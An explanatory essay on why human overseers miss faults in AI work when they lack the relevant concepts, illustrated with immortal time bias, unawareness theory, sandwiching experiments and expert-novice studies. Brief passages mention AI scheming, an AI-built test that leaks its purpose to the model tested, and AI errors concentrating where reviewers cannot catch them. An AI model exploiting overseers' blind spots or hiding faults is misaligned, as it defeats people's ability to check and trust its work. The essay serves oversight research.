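# Overseeing an AI when the overseer lacks the concepts to know where to look

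## The difference between lacking skill and lacking concepts

AI oversight means checking an AI system's work before anyone relies on it. The overseer is the person or group who decides whether to accept the work, such as an engineer about to merge a program, an official about to act on a policy report, or a scientist about to build on an analysis. Overseers used to know more about the task than the machine did, but often they no longer do. Researchers use "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are at the task. Amodei and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2016, mainly wanted to make limited human attention go further. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) moved the emphasis to supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to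 the task". The methods remain experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has documented a leading AI developer using them in production.

An overseer has an information gap when they would recognise a fault from the evidence but haven't been shown it. They have a skill gap when they know which check the work needs but can't do it well. They have a concept gap when they don't know that a kind of fault exists, and so never think to check for it. The concept gap is the hardest for the overseer to notice, because nothing in the checks they do shows them that another is missing.

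### One drug trial, three overseers

Suppose an AI system analyses a 100-patient trial of a drug that does nothing. Twenty patients die before they could start the drug, and the analysis counts them as untreated. Of the 80 left, 40 take the drug and 40 do not, and 10 die in each group. The AI's summary reports that 10 of 40 treated patients died, compared with 30 of 60 untreated patients, and concludes that the drug halves the risk of death.

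| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from enrolment | 10 of 40 died (25%) | 30 of 60 died (50%) |
| Counting from the day the drug became available | 10 of 40 died (25%) | 10 of 40 died (25%) |

Every figure in the summary is correct, but the error is in when the counting began. Patients had to live long enough to take the drug to enter the treated column, so all 20 early deaths are in the other column. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) defines immortal time as a period of follow-up in which, by design, the outcome cannot occur. It attributes the version in this example to researchers deciding who counts as treated based on what happened after patients joined the study.

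A trial statistician who reads the summary will want to know when the counting began. If the summary gives two percentages and no dates, she has an information gap, which a list of dates closes. The list shows her that 20 deaths occurred before anyone had taken a dose.

A junior analyst has the dates and has heard of immortal time bias, but regroups the patients badly. He lacks skill, so practice, more time or a better tool would help.

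Suppose an able accountant who has never come across the idea is given the whole file, including the dates. The accountant recomputes both percentages, confirms that the groups add up to 100, looks for duplicated patients and finds none. A standard significance test (a chi-squared statistic of 6.25) shows that luck alone would produce so large a difference about once in eighty trials. All the checks pass, and the accountant becomes more confident in the result. More data would not help, because a trial ten times the size with the same flaw would make the false result look firmer.

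Professionals miss faults of this kind. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) examines a study of 22,620 older patients in Ontario who had left hospital after treatment for chronic lung disease. The researchers counted as users everyone who filled a prescription for an inhaled steroid within 90 days, and reported 29% fewer deaths among them. Suissa reworked the study in round numbers, with 1,000 deaths among users, 1,400 among non-users, and 9,000 person-years of follow-up in each group. This gives death rates of 11.1 and 15.6 per 100 person-years, a ratio of 0.71. But if users waited 45 days on average for their first prescription, about 1,500 of their person-years came before they started the drug. No deaths among users could fall in that period, because patients had to survive until their first prescription to be counted as users. When Suissa moved those years to the untreated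 group, both rates became 13.3. In a later randomised trial with 6,112 patients, the steroid alone did no better than placebo.

Another team that Suissa examined put "free of immortal time bias" in its paper's title, yet left out of its comparison group 2,769 patients who started the steroid later in the year. This also left out a large amount of untreated time in which nobody could have died. Including those patients changed a reported 30% benefit to a ratio of 1.48, which points towards harm. This team could name the bias and still missed it, so it lacked skill rather than the concept. The Ontario researchers' error is harder to classify, because a published paper seldom shows whether researchers lacked a concept or failed to apply it. Epidemiologists first identified the bias in the 1970s and Yang and colleagues still find it widespread, so a concept can be known in a field for half a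 century without every reader having it.

An AI system's work can contain faults that take no expertise to fix. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical AI research agent that builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model being tested can read the file name and learn what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer may not think to look for it. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI-written safety assessments to drift over time towards concepts that are unfamiliar to people in general.

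### What more effort can and cannot raise

A simple product keeps the gaps apart:

P(catch) = P(nameable) × P(find, if nameable)

The chance that an overseer catches a fault is the chance that they can name that kind of fault, multiplied by the chance that they find it if they can name it. More evidence, more time and training in technique can improve the overseer's chance of finding the kinds of fault they can already name, but only new concepts let them name more kinds.

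Suppose an overseer faces 100 faults over a year and has the concepts to recognize 60 of them. If she finds half of those, she catches 30. With more time, she might find 90% of them, or 54. Even if she checked flawlessly, she would still miss the other 40 because she lacks the concepts to recognize them.

Improving skill sometimes helps more than learning new concepts. If the same overseer still finds only half of what she looks for, but learns an idea that covers ten more faults, she catches 35 faults instead of 30, a much smaller gain than she got from the extra hours. Skill and concepts each help more when the other is already strong, so new concepts matter most to overseers who are already careful.

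The formula is a simplification. It leaves out luck, though people sometimes find a fault they had no name for because a total looks odd, and it leaves out checks that work without any understanding of the subject. It also treats "nameable" as a sharp category, though the real boundary is blurred. Someone who has never heard of "immortal time bias" (also called "survivor bias" or "time-dependent bias") but habitually asks whether both groups were counted from the same day has the concept. Someone who knows only the maxim "compare like with like" partly has it, and will check the patients' ages but perhaps not the starting dates. Effort can widen the list, but only if it goes into study rather than further checking.

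The share of faults an overseer can name also depends on which faults occur. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an AI on human approval leaves its errors concentrated among the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch. An adversary who places faults deliberately could lower the share further.

### Why a missing concept is not a small probability

Economists who study unawareness would say that the accountant never conceived of a misplaced starting date, which is different from underestimating the risk by giving it a probability of one in a thousand when it deserved one in ten. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) calls this a "lack of conception rather than the lack of information". A person facing risk can list the possibilities and put a probability on each. A person facing ambiguity can list them but struggles with the probabilities. An unaware person's list leaves out some of the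 possibilities.

The difference shows up in choices. In *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013), Schipper works with "null" events, which don't affect what a person chooses. If a reader of the drug trial feels certain that both groups were counted from the same day, the possibility of different days is null for her, but the possibility of the same day is not, because she would bet on it. Both are null for the accountant, who has no view on starting dates. The two kinds of overseer also respond differently to evidence. A reader who gave the fault one chance in a thousand would raise that figure on seeing a cluster of deaths in the first week, but the accountant has no figure to raise. Asking "When did the counting begin for each group?" would change the accountant's position at once, even though the question contains no information about the answer.

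*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) presents an impossibility proof that set off much of the formal work on unawareness. Its everyday example is a man who contracts to have a house built and does not foresee that city regulations forbid a driveway where he wants it. He does not know about the regulation, and it would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know about it.

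Standard economic models of knowledge start from a set of every possible state of the world, and a person's knowledge consists in ruling some of those states out. Dekel and colleagues ask three things of any model of unawareness:

- Someone unaware of a thing does not know it, and does not know that they do not know it.
- Nobody can know that they are unaware of some specific thing.
- Someone unaware of a thing is also unaware of being unaware of it.

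Each sounds harmless. Add the usual assumption that a person knows whatever holds in every possible state, and they collide. Suppose the accountant is unaware of the starting-date problem. Then the accountant is also unaware of this unawareness, and so does not know the statement "I do not know that I am unaware of it". But nobody can ever know such a thing about themselves, so the statement holds in every state, and the standard model therefore credits the accountant with knowing it. The contradiction disappears only if the accountant was never unaware of anything. Schipper compresses the proof into one line, with U for "is unaware of", K for "knows", ¬ for "not", E for the event and S for the set of all states:

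U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

If we model the overseer as knowing every possibility and being unsure only which one is true, we assume the overseer already has the concepts they actually lack.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004), a working version of an article published in 2006, replaces the single list with many, ordered by how rich a vocabulary each one uses. A person with a poor vocabulary can reason perfectly within it but cannot describe an event it leaves out, or the opposite of that event, and so cannot even ask whether the event will happen. In the paper's example, the owner of a firm knows that a lawsuit may be coming but has never thought of a possible innovation, while the buyer has thought of the innovation but never of the lawsuit. Both can negotiate over the price without an error of logic, yet each leaves out something that affects it.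 The accountant's vocabulary likewise covers wrong sums, altered records and bad luck, but not starting dates.

Some theorists dispute how widely the 1998 result applies. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) accepts the proof but denies that it rules out every standard model, and Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, shows that slightly weakening one axiom is enough to avoid the result. This dispute is about which mathematics can represent unawareness, and the difference between doubting an idea and never having had it does not depend on the answer.

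A person can be unaware of a particular fault and still know that their list of faults is incomplete. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018) gives the example of a family doctor who sends a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist will think of things the doctor would not, but cannot say which things, because naming them would require already being aware of them. In the logic, "I know that there is something I am missing" can be true even when "there is something that I know I am missing" is false.

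This general modesty is useful because it gives the doctor a reason to refer the patient, and the overseer a reason to trust the AI less or call a specialist. But neither of them can use it to work out where to look, and the nameable share stays the same until somebody supplies the missing idea. The doctor at least knows whom to call, while an overseer whose AI system has surpassed every available specialist may have only another AI to ask.

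### Sandwiching, and which gaps it reproduces

A method of oversight is hard to test when no human can tell whether the AI's work is right, because then no human can tell whether the overseer judged it well. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed testing on tasks at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. Researchers would look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. Her examples include people who cannot code trying to match software engineers, and people who barely know French trying to match bilingual translators. The approach is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. In Bowman and colleagues' version, the non-experts may use any help except from the experts, who only grade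 the result at the end.

Their own experiment was a simplified trial run that used existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chat model. The MMLU questions came largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The QuALITY questions were about short stories of some 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had only five minutes. Participants alone scored 57% on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY, the model alone scored at best 66% and 67%, and participants working with the model scored 75% and 77%. These figures exclude one of the five participants in each group, who scored too well unaided to count as a non-expert.

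The story task reproduces an information gap. Participants could have answered by reading the text, and they coped by asking the model for quotations and searching the story for them. The exam questions go somewhat further, since participants often lacked the relevant facts and terms, and several routinely asked for definitions first. But a multiple-choice question states the issue and includes the right answer among the options, so participants never have to realise that there is something to check. They also learned the correct answer after every question, which Bowman and colleagues list as a limitation because a real overseer gets no such help in finding out which methods work. Even with these two advantages, some participants accepted false claims that sounded confident. On the MMLU questions where the participants' pooled vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, 81% of the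 answers were right.

Hidden texts became a common stand-in for expertise because repeatable test settings are hard to find. Julian Michael explains this in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge. Researchers often let the "expert" read a story that the "non-expert" cannot see. A commenter on Cotra's post had already suggested creating non-experts by withholding time or facts. Hiding the story is a clean design, but the judge still knows that there is a story. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman later pointed to GPQA, a harder test whose science questions depend on difficult concepts and on working knowledge that specialists rarely write down. That comes closer to a concept gap, though the judge still learns from the question what is at issue.

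A recent application shows how easily a design can close the gap. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which non-experts specify websites by answering a sequence of small multiple-choice or ranking questions from an AI. With one model, 55% of the user's requirements reached the final document, compared with 36% in free conversation. Users could answer "DontKnow" to a question they didn't understand, but only because the AI had asked it. In the main tests, another AI played the user and could see the full target document.

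Sandwiching can reproduce a real concept gap if researchers give the drug summary to people who have never heard of immortal time bias, ask only whether to accept it, and have epidemiologists grade the verdicts. This design cannot test for faults that the graders don't know about either, because nobody would record the miss. Cotra expects techniques that work without the experts' knowledge to have a good chance of still working when models surpass the best humans. That seems reasonable for a technique that leads overseers to questions they did not have, but much less so for one that only helps them answer the experimenter's questions. In the discussion under her post, a critic doubted that people would understand enough "to even ask the right questions" and compared the arrangement to a business owner, who knows what the business needs, drawing up a contract with a lawyer, who knows the law.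 The critic wrote that even after centuries of such arrangements, an owner who also knew the law would usually get a much better contract.

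## What experts notice and novices pass over

The accountant in the drug example missed the fault despite having the same file a trial statistician would have had. Psychologists have recreated this situation many times by giving experts and beginners identical material and recording what each group notices. Since both groups have all the evidence, a lack of information can't explain what the beginners miss.

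### Sorting physics problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems in mechanics, the physics of forces and motion, to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of the subject. Each person sorted the problems into piles by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper. The doctoral students made 8.4 piles on average and the undergraduates 8.6, and people in both groups nearly reproduced their own piles when they sorted again, so by these measures the two groups' work was equally orderly. The undergraduates were quicker the first time, taking 30 seconds a problem against the doctoral students' 45.

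The undergraduates and doctoral students sorted the problems into different piles. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired two problems that look nothing alike, because both can be solved using the law of conservation of energy.

To check this reading, the researchers wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the governing laws varied separately. Two of the problems differed only in their final question but required different laws. A student who had taken one mechanics course again sorted by objects. He also put two momentum problems under conservation of energy because their wording mentioned energy. A physics professor's sorting matched the researchers' own analysis on all but one problem.

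The beginners had noticed the important words. In a separate test, eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was, and the experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices'. The experts differed in what they inferred from the text. Two physicists, explaining how they chose an approach, cited features they had to work out, such as "a before and after situation" or "no external forces". Two students with A grades cited things the text named, such as friction and gravity. Similarly, the accountant can read an enrolment date and a first-dose date without forming the idea of immortal time.

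Chi and colleagues asked novices and experts for everything they knew about inclined planes. One novice listed the angle, the mass of the block and the coefficients of friction, and mentioned conservation of energy at the very end. An expert began with that law and said when it applies. Chi and colleagues concluded that the novice knew which cues mattered but not what to do with them. An overseer who has heard of "immortal time bias" in a lecture may likewise not know how to use the concept.

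These groups were small, and the second sorting experiment relied on only a few people. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, gave a similar exercise to three classes of more than a hundred students each. Their related paper, *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, reports findings that contrast with the original ones, so first-year students may not all sort like the eight in Pittsburgh. The Pittsburgh study does show that careful, consistent work can follow the wrong features throughout, but it did not measure intelligence, and doctoral students in physics are a selected group.

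The National Academies' *How Experts Differ from Novices* describes a math problem with impossible conditions. Someone saws a board in two. One piece is two-thirds as long as the whole board, and the other is four feet longer than the first. How long was the board? If L is the board's length, the second piece must be L/3, so L/3 = 2L/3 + 4, which gives L = -12 feet. People with expertise in mathematics quickly saw that no such board could exist. Some students applied the equations without noticing this and reported a negative length. Their algebra was correct, so rechecking it would not have revealed the problem.

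### Remembering chess positions

Chess offers a way to test whether experts simply have better memories or quicker minds, because an experimenter can rearrange the pieces to remove the structure found in real games. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On middle-game boards with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the same pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and playing strength made no difference.

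If the master simply had a better memory, he should have remembered more on both kinds of board. Chase and Simon's explanation is that people can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but each of a master's items is a familiar cluster of four or five pieces that attack, defend or shelter one another. In a further set of nine positions, the master recognised four but scored only slightly higher on those (83%) than on the rest (79%), so he was not relying on memory of particular games. The National Academies chapter adds that ten- and eleven-year-olds who played chess remembered more pieces than college students who didn't, although the students were better at remembering strings of numbers.

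The experiment tested only three players, and later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even when the pieces are placed at random. Their advantage is much larger for positions from real games.

Chase and Simon also cite the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer. Masters think of good moves to examine, while weaker players spend their time analysing bad ones. This is an example of the difference between finding and naming described in the previous section. Extra thinking time lets a weaker player analyse more moves, but it helps little if the right move is never among them.

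### Three ways to miss a nodule

In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be cancer. They divided the missed nodules into three groups, based on whether the clinicians had looked at them and for how long. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) reports that a gaze within 2.8 degrees of a nodule counted as looking at it, and that 600 milliseconds separated a passing look from a long one.

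| Kind of miss | What the reader did | Share of misses | Nearest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never looked at the nodule | About 30% | Information |
| Recognition error | Looked briefly and moved on | About 25% | Concept |
| Decision error | Looked for longer, then dismissed it | About 45% | Skill |

The last column is approximate. A search error resembles an information gap because the reader might have recognised the nodule if they had looked at it, but the whole film was available to them. A reader may skip a region because they are rushing, have poor technique, or don't know that anything could be hidden there. The last of these is a concept gap, although the eye-tracker shows only that the reader didn't look at the region.

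The clinicians in the study were all looking for nodules, so they had the concept, and strictly none of their misses came from lacking it. In a recognition error, the reader's eyes passed over a nodule but the reader failed to separate it from the background, which is a failure of skill. To an observer this looks the same as a missing concept, because in both cases the eyes land on the fault and nothing registers. A decision error is the clearest case of a miss without a concept gap, since the reader noticed something and judged it wrongly, though a reader who lingers over a spot and calls it harmless may lack some finer idea of what makes a spot suspicious.

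The percentages also depend on the method and the material. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that a single time limit may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in a simulated flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors.

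A comparison of students with specialists is closer to the concept gap. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports on a study in which medical students and radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The radiologists showed signs of unconscious detection, but the students looked no longer at nodules they had missed than at healthy tissue. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which radiologists benefited from being told which spots they had stared at without reporting. The same prompt would have helped the students little, because they had not looked longer at the nodules they missed.

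Experts can also sense a fault they cannot locate. Wu and Wolfe describe experiments in which radiologists saw a mammogram for as little as a quarter of a second and judged whether it was abnormal. They did better than chance, but they could not locate the abnormality better than chance. They still judged better than chance when the image showed only the patient's other breast, which had no visible tumour. An overseer with this sense would know that a piece of work needs a second look but not which check to run. The sense presumably comes from long experience with similar cases, which nobody has when an AI system starts producing a new kind of work.

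### Jurors and the missing control group

Unlike a visible nodule, the fault in the drug trial was partly an absence, because the analysis lacked a fair comparison. The closest human test of noticing an absence comes from mock trials. American judges have had to screen scientific evidence for reliability since a Supreme Court ruling in 1993, and psychologists wanted to know whether jurors could spot unreliable evidence that judges had admitted.

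In a 2009 experiment by McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez, people eligible for jury service read about a workplace harassment case. An expert for the plaintiff described her study of whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. In the sound version, she had assigned men at random to see sexualised or ordinary advertisements, and a woman who did not know which they had seen then interviewed them. Other participants read one of three flawed versions:

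- The study had no control group: every man saw the sexualised advertisements.
- The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have affected the result.
- One woman interviewed all the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed all the rest, so a difference between the groups might have come from the interviewers. This is a confound, a second cause tangled up with the one under study.

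*I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) reports that the jurors rated the evidence and the expert lower when the study lacked a control group, but not when it had either of the other flaws. None of the flaws changed the verdicts. The paper's own experiment tested 223 Californians with a different case, a 16-page summary of a child abuse trial in which a defence expert described research on children's memory. Participants again rated the study without a control group lower than the sound one, and did not reliably mark down the studies with a confound or a biased interviewer.

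Every participant could read the sentence that contained the confound. It was an ordinary description of who had interviewed whom, and a reader would notice the defect only by asking what would have happened if one person had interviewed everybody. Jurors did better with the missing control group, probably because "Compared with what?" is a more everyday question. In a 2008 experiment, the jurors who favoured the study with a control group were those who enjoy effortful thinking, as one would expect if they could already understand the idea and only had to apply it.

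The experiments measured ratings, which only indirectly show what jurors noticed. A juror might notice the second interviewer but think it didn't matter. In the 2010 study, about 28 people read each of the eight versions of the trial, so a small effect could have gone undetected. Summaries of this research also disagree. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, a first-person account of Kovera's research, says that jurors missed all three flaws, including the missing control group, which is a stronger claim than the ratings support. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* makes the narrower claim that mock jurors responded to missing control groups but not to subtler problems.

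Legal training did not give judges or attorneys the concepts they needed to spot the flaws. When Kovera and McAuliff gave judges the harassment case, 17% would have admitted the sound study, 11% the one without a control group, 17% the one with the confound and 24% the one with the biased interviewer, and these differences were not reliable. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 95% of attorneys said they would move to exclude the testimony, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. An overseer who rejected AI work this way would stop some faulty work, but the rejections would not show where the faults were.

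*I Spy with My Little Eye* cites a survey in which nearly 80% of judges said expert testimony was rarely too technical for them. The Supreme Court had told judges to consider falsifiability, meaning whether evidence could prove a theory wrong, but in another survey only 5% of state judges showed a clear understanding of it, and few asked the interviewers what the word meant.

### What experts stop looking at

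Part of expertise is learning what to ignore, which works well as long as faults stay in their usual places. Wu and Wolfe compare a radiologist to someone looking for a pepper grinder, who sensibly never checks the kitchen floor. They cite a study of lung scans in which radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue, yet that portion contained 75% of the nodules.

In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search stacks of lung images for nodules. In the last case, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla across five of the images, large enough that people saw it easily in control tests. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it. Those who missed it spent nearly six seconds on the five images and looked directly at the gorilla for about a third of a second on average. Wu and Wolfe therefore class most of these misses as recognition errors. A radiologist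 looking for something small, round and white directs attention by those features, and a gorilla has none of them. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to see something in full view because attention is on another task.

Wu and Wolfe accept that missing a gorilla doesn't matter in radiology, since gorillas don't occur in lungs, and they describe a laboratory task without that weakness. Volunteers looked for three specific pictures and for any member of three broad categories, such as animals or hats. They found the specific pictures easily but missed more than 30% of the items from the categories, even though they knew to look for them. This is a reason to worry about giving an overseer a precise checklist and adding "and anything else that looks wrong".

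The radiologists also all knew what a gorilla was but had no reason to look for one, so their misses are not concept gaps. In the previous section's product, the kinds of fault an overseer can name and the chance of finding each are separate quantities. The gorilla experiment suggests that they interact, because searching hard for one kind of fault lowers the chance of seeing another. Finding a fault can have a similar effect, since radiologists who have spotted one abnormality become less likely to report a second in the same image. In many of these cases their eyes do reach the second abnormality, although researchers once attributed such misses to ending the search too early.

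Whether expertise makes this blindness worse is less certain. The strongest evidence that it does comes from *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, in which Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in one of the prints in a fingerprint-matching task. Professional analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did, which Robson and Tangen attributed to the analysts' skill at filtering out what is irrelevant to a match. But in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022) pooled 14 earlier studies with 1,153 participants and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected item. The odds ratio was 1.33 in the experts' favour, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are consistent with a moderate benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The safest reading is that experts miss things they aren't looking for about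 as often as novices do.

A specialist reviewing AI work has an advantage only with the kinds of fault their training covered. Someone who has reviewed many human-written experiments has learned to pass quickly over details such as the name of a file. Such a reviewer may be no better than a newcomer at noticing the revealing test name that Bowkis and colleagues imagined, and will probably feel more certain.

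Some expert concepts carry over to unfamiliar material. In a study described in the National Academies chapter, historians and gifted high-school students took a test of facts about the American Revolution and then interpreted documents from the period. Historians who specialised in other fields knew only a third of the facts, and several students outscored several of them. But the specialists in Asian and medieval history interpreted the documents as well as the Americanists did, and far better than the students, because they knew how to weigh conflicting sources and look for corroboration. A reviewer who has similarly general concepts, and knows to ask how each group came to be in a comparison, for example, has a better chance of finding a new kind of fault than one who knows only a list of past errors. If someone can think of a different question to ask, rereading the work with that question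 in mind should also help, since the radiologists missed the gorilla while looking for nodules.

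## Why people without the vocabulary ask and search badly

An overseer who doubts their own grasp of a piece of AI work can ask questions about it or look things up, but either way they must first put what they don't understand into words. In the drug trial, asking "When did the counting begin for each group?" or searching the web for "immortal time bias" would have exposed the fault, but the accountant had no reason to do either.

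### Questions about a text editor

Miyake and Norman (1978) noticed that beginners asked few questions at a seminar on computer techniques meant for them, and that experienced programmers dominated the discussion. In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, they tested whether this was a general pattern. They split 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers into four groups of 15. Two groups first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning to print, delete and add lines with a simple text editor. Then all 60 read a manual for a different editor, a sentence or two at a time, and said aloud every thought and question that came to mind. The experimenter never answered, so that everyone had the same information.

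Half the students had an easy manual, which used everyday language and gave examples before explanations. The other half had a hard one, which was more technical and began with abstract explanations. Miyake and Norman counted the concepts each student asked about, ignoring repeats, paraphrases and questions without content.

| Concepts asked about | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 15.1 (adjusted 2.1) | 12.5 (adjusted 1.1) |
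| Trained students | 5.9 (adjusted 0.8) | 15.3 (adjusted 1.8) |

The adjusted scores account for how talkative each student was. Before reading the manual, every student read a deliberately obscure explanation of Owari, an African board game. None of them knew the game, so differences in how much they asked about it reflected how readily they spoke up. Each extra question about the game went with about 1.7 extra questions about the editor, so Miyake and Norman divided each student's number of questions about the editor by 1.7 times their number of questions about the game. The novices with the hard manual happened to be the most talkative group, averaging 7.2 questions about the game against 4.7 to 5.5 in the other groups, which inflated their raw count of 12.5 questions about the editor.

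The totals alone prove little. Trained students may have asked less about the easy manual because they needed less, and novices with the hard manual still asked a fair amount. But those novices asked less than other novices did about the easy manual, while trained students asked far more about the hard one. If people asked whenever they lacked something, the novices with the hard manual should have asked the most. Neither a talent for asking questions among trained students nor general obscurity in the hard manual would explain these opposite effects. This crossing pattern is statistically reliable with or without the adjustment. The trained students' lead on the hard manual is weaker evidence, because the raw difference of 2.8 concepts is small compared with the standard deviation of 7.6 in each group.

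The novices did try to understand the hard manual, turning back to earlier pages about twice as often as novices with the easy one. Miyake and Norman's explanation is that these students could not tell which missing piece of knowledge would let them go on.

### Fewer questions, or vaguer ones

Later research has not supported the idea that people with a middling amount of knowledge ask the most questions. Van der Meij (1994), in *Student Questioning*, reports that nine out of ten studies find that less knowledgeable people ask more, the reverse of what the seminar suggested. The number of questions is also a poor measure of need. In a classroom experiment that van der Meij ran with two students, pupils asked almost twice as many questions as usual about exercises they already knew how to do. Miyake and Norman's result may hold only where the material is far beyond the reader, as it is for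 many overseers.

People's knowledge affects what kind of questions they ask more consistently than how many. In van der Meij's *Question asking*, ten- and eleven-year-olds had to work out the meanings of words. When they had to produce their own questions, the children with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones. Verbal ability has a similar effect. In another of his studies, a child with high verbal ability asked whether "estimation" had something to do with making a guess, while a child with low verbal ability asked whether "imitate" had something to do with doing something. Some of the children with low verbal ability gave up partway through a question. Adults show the pattern too. When people could ask for any information they wanted before making a chocolate mousse, those who knew more about cooking asked more about how to organise the task and what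 the result should be like.

A general question like "Is this analysis sound?" lets the AI choose which possible faults to mention, and a confident "yes" with three good reasons would satisfy the accountant. A specific question about starting dates gives the AI much less choice about what to mention.

Van der Meij divides asking into three stages: becoming puzzled, forming the question and getting an answer. The accountant never became puzzled, because all the checks passed. Graesser and Person likewise report that students who know little about a subject struggle to recognise gaps in their knowledge, including when a problem lacks data they need. Their evidence includes Miyake and Norman's work, so the two sources are not fully independent. Students also keep questions to themselves for fear of looking stupid. An overseer working alone with an AI system may avoid that embarrassment, but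 this helps only with questions they have already thought of.

### Searching for something without a name

People who want the same thing often use different words for it. Someone removing a computer file might try "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash". Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, collected the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five kinds of computer application. In all five, the chance that two people favoured the same word was below 20%. A system that recognises only one word for each thing will therefore fail most people on their first try. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, adds that 20 synonyms for a command raised the chance of a match to only about 80%.

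Designers can add synonyms, and modern search engines match related meanings, but both help people who know what they are looking for. Immortal time bias has several names, and a search engine could connect them if the accountant typed any one. But the accountant would more probably search for "significance test for two death rates". That search would return accurate pages about the chi-squared test, which the drug summary passes.

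Experts search the web differently from non-experts. In *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, White, Dumais and Teevan (2009) used search logs to compare the two groups in medicine, finance, law and computer science. Tamine and Chouquet (2016), in *On the impact of domain expertise on query formulation*, report that the analysis covered 90 million search sessions and found differences in the length and vocabulary of queries, the sites people visited and how often they succeeded. Experts succeeded more often only within their own field, according to Palotti, Hanbury and colleagues (2015) in *How Users Search and What They Search for in the Medical Domain*. Finance experts searching for medical information did no better than non-experts, so general skill at searching can't explain the advantage.

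The measures were crude, however. White and colleagues counted a session as successful if it ended with a click on a result, whether or not the page was useful. They identified medical experts by their visits to PubMed, a database of medical research, although about a third of its users are laypeople. A smaller study did not have to sort people into experts and laypeople, because it followed the same microbiology students before, just after and six months after a course. Palotti and colleagues report that the students chose better search terms as they learned more. In pilot experiments at New York University, non-programmers also searched poorly.

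Wording might matter less with a chatbot. In a student project at Delft University of Technology, *The Effects of Domain Expertise on a User's Conversational Search*, Sobha and Hauff found no significant difference between experts and novices in jargon, message length or time taken. But the project did not assess whether anyone found a good answer or asked the right question.

### Half an hour with the web

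The GPQA science test, which Bowman recommended for oversight experiments, gives a rough measure of the expertise that searching cannot replace. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions to resist web searches, and the test's creators had other people try them in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field scored 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. People who held or were working towards doctorates in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions on which they recognised clear mistakes in retrospect.

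Each question has four options, so guessing alone scores 25%. If people either work out an answer or guess at random, then a score of 34% means that they worked out about 12% of the answers:

0.12 + (0.88 × 0.25) = 0.34

By the same calculation, the specialists worked out about 53% of the answers. The calculation is crude, since people can often rule out one or two options, but it shows how little the searching achieved.

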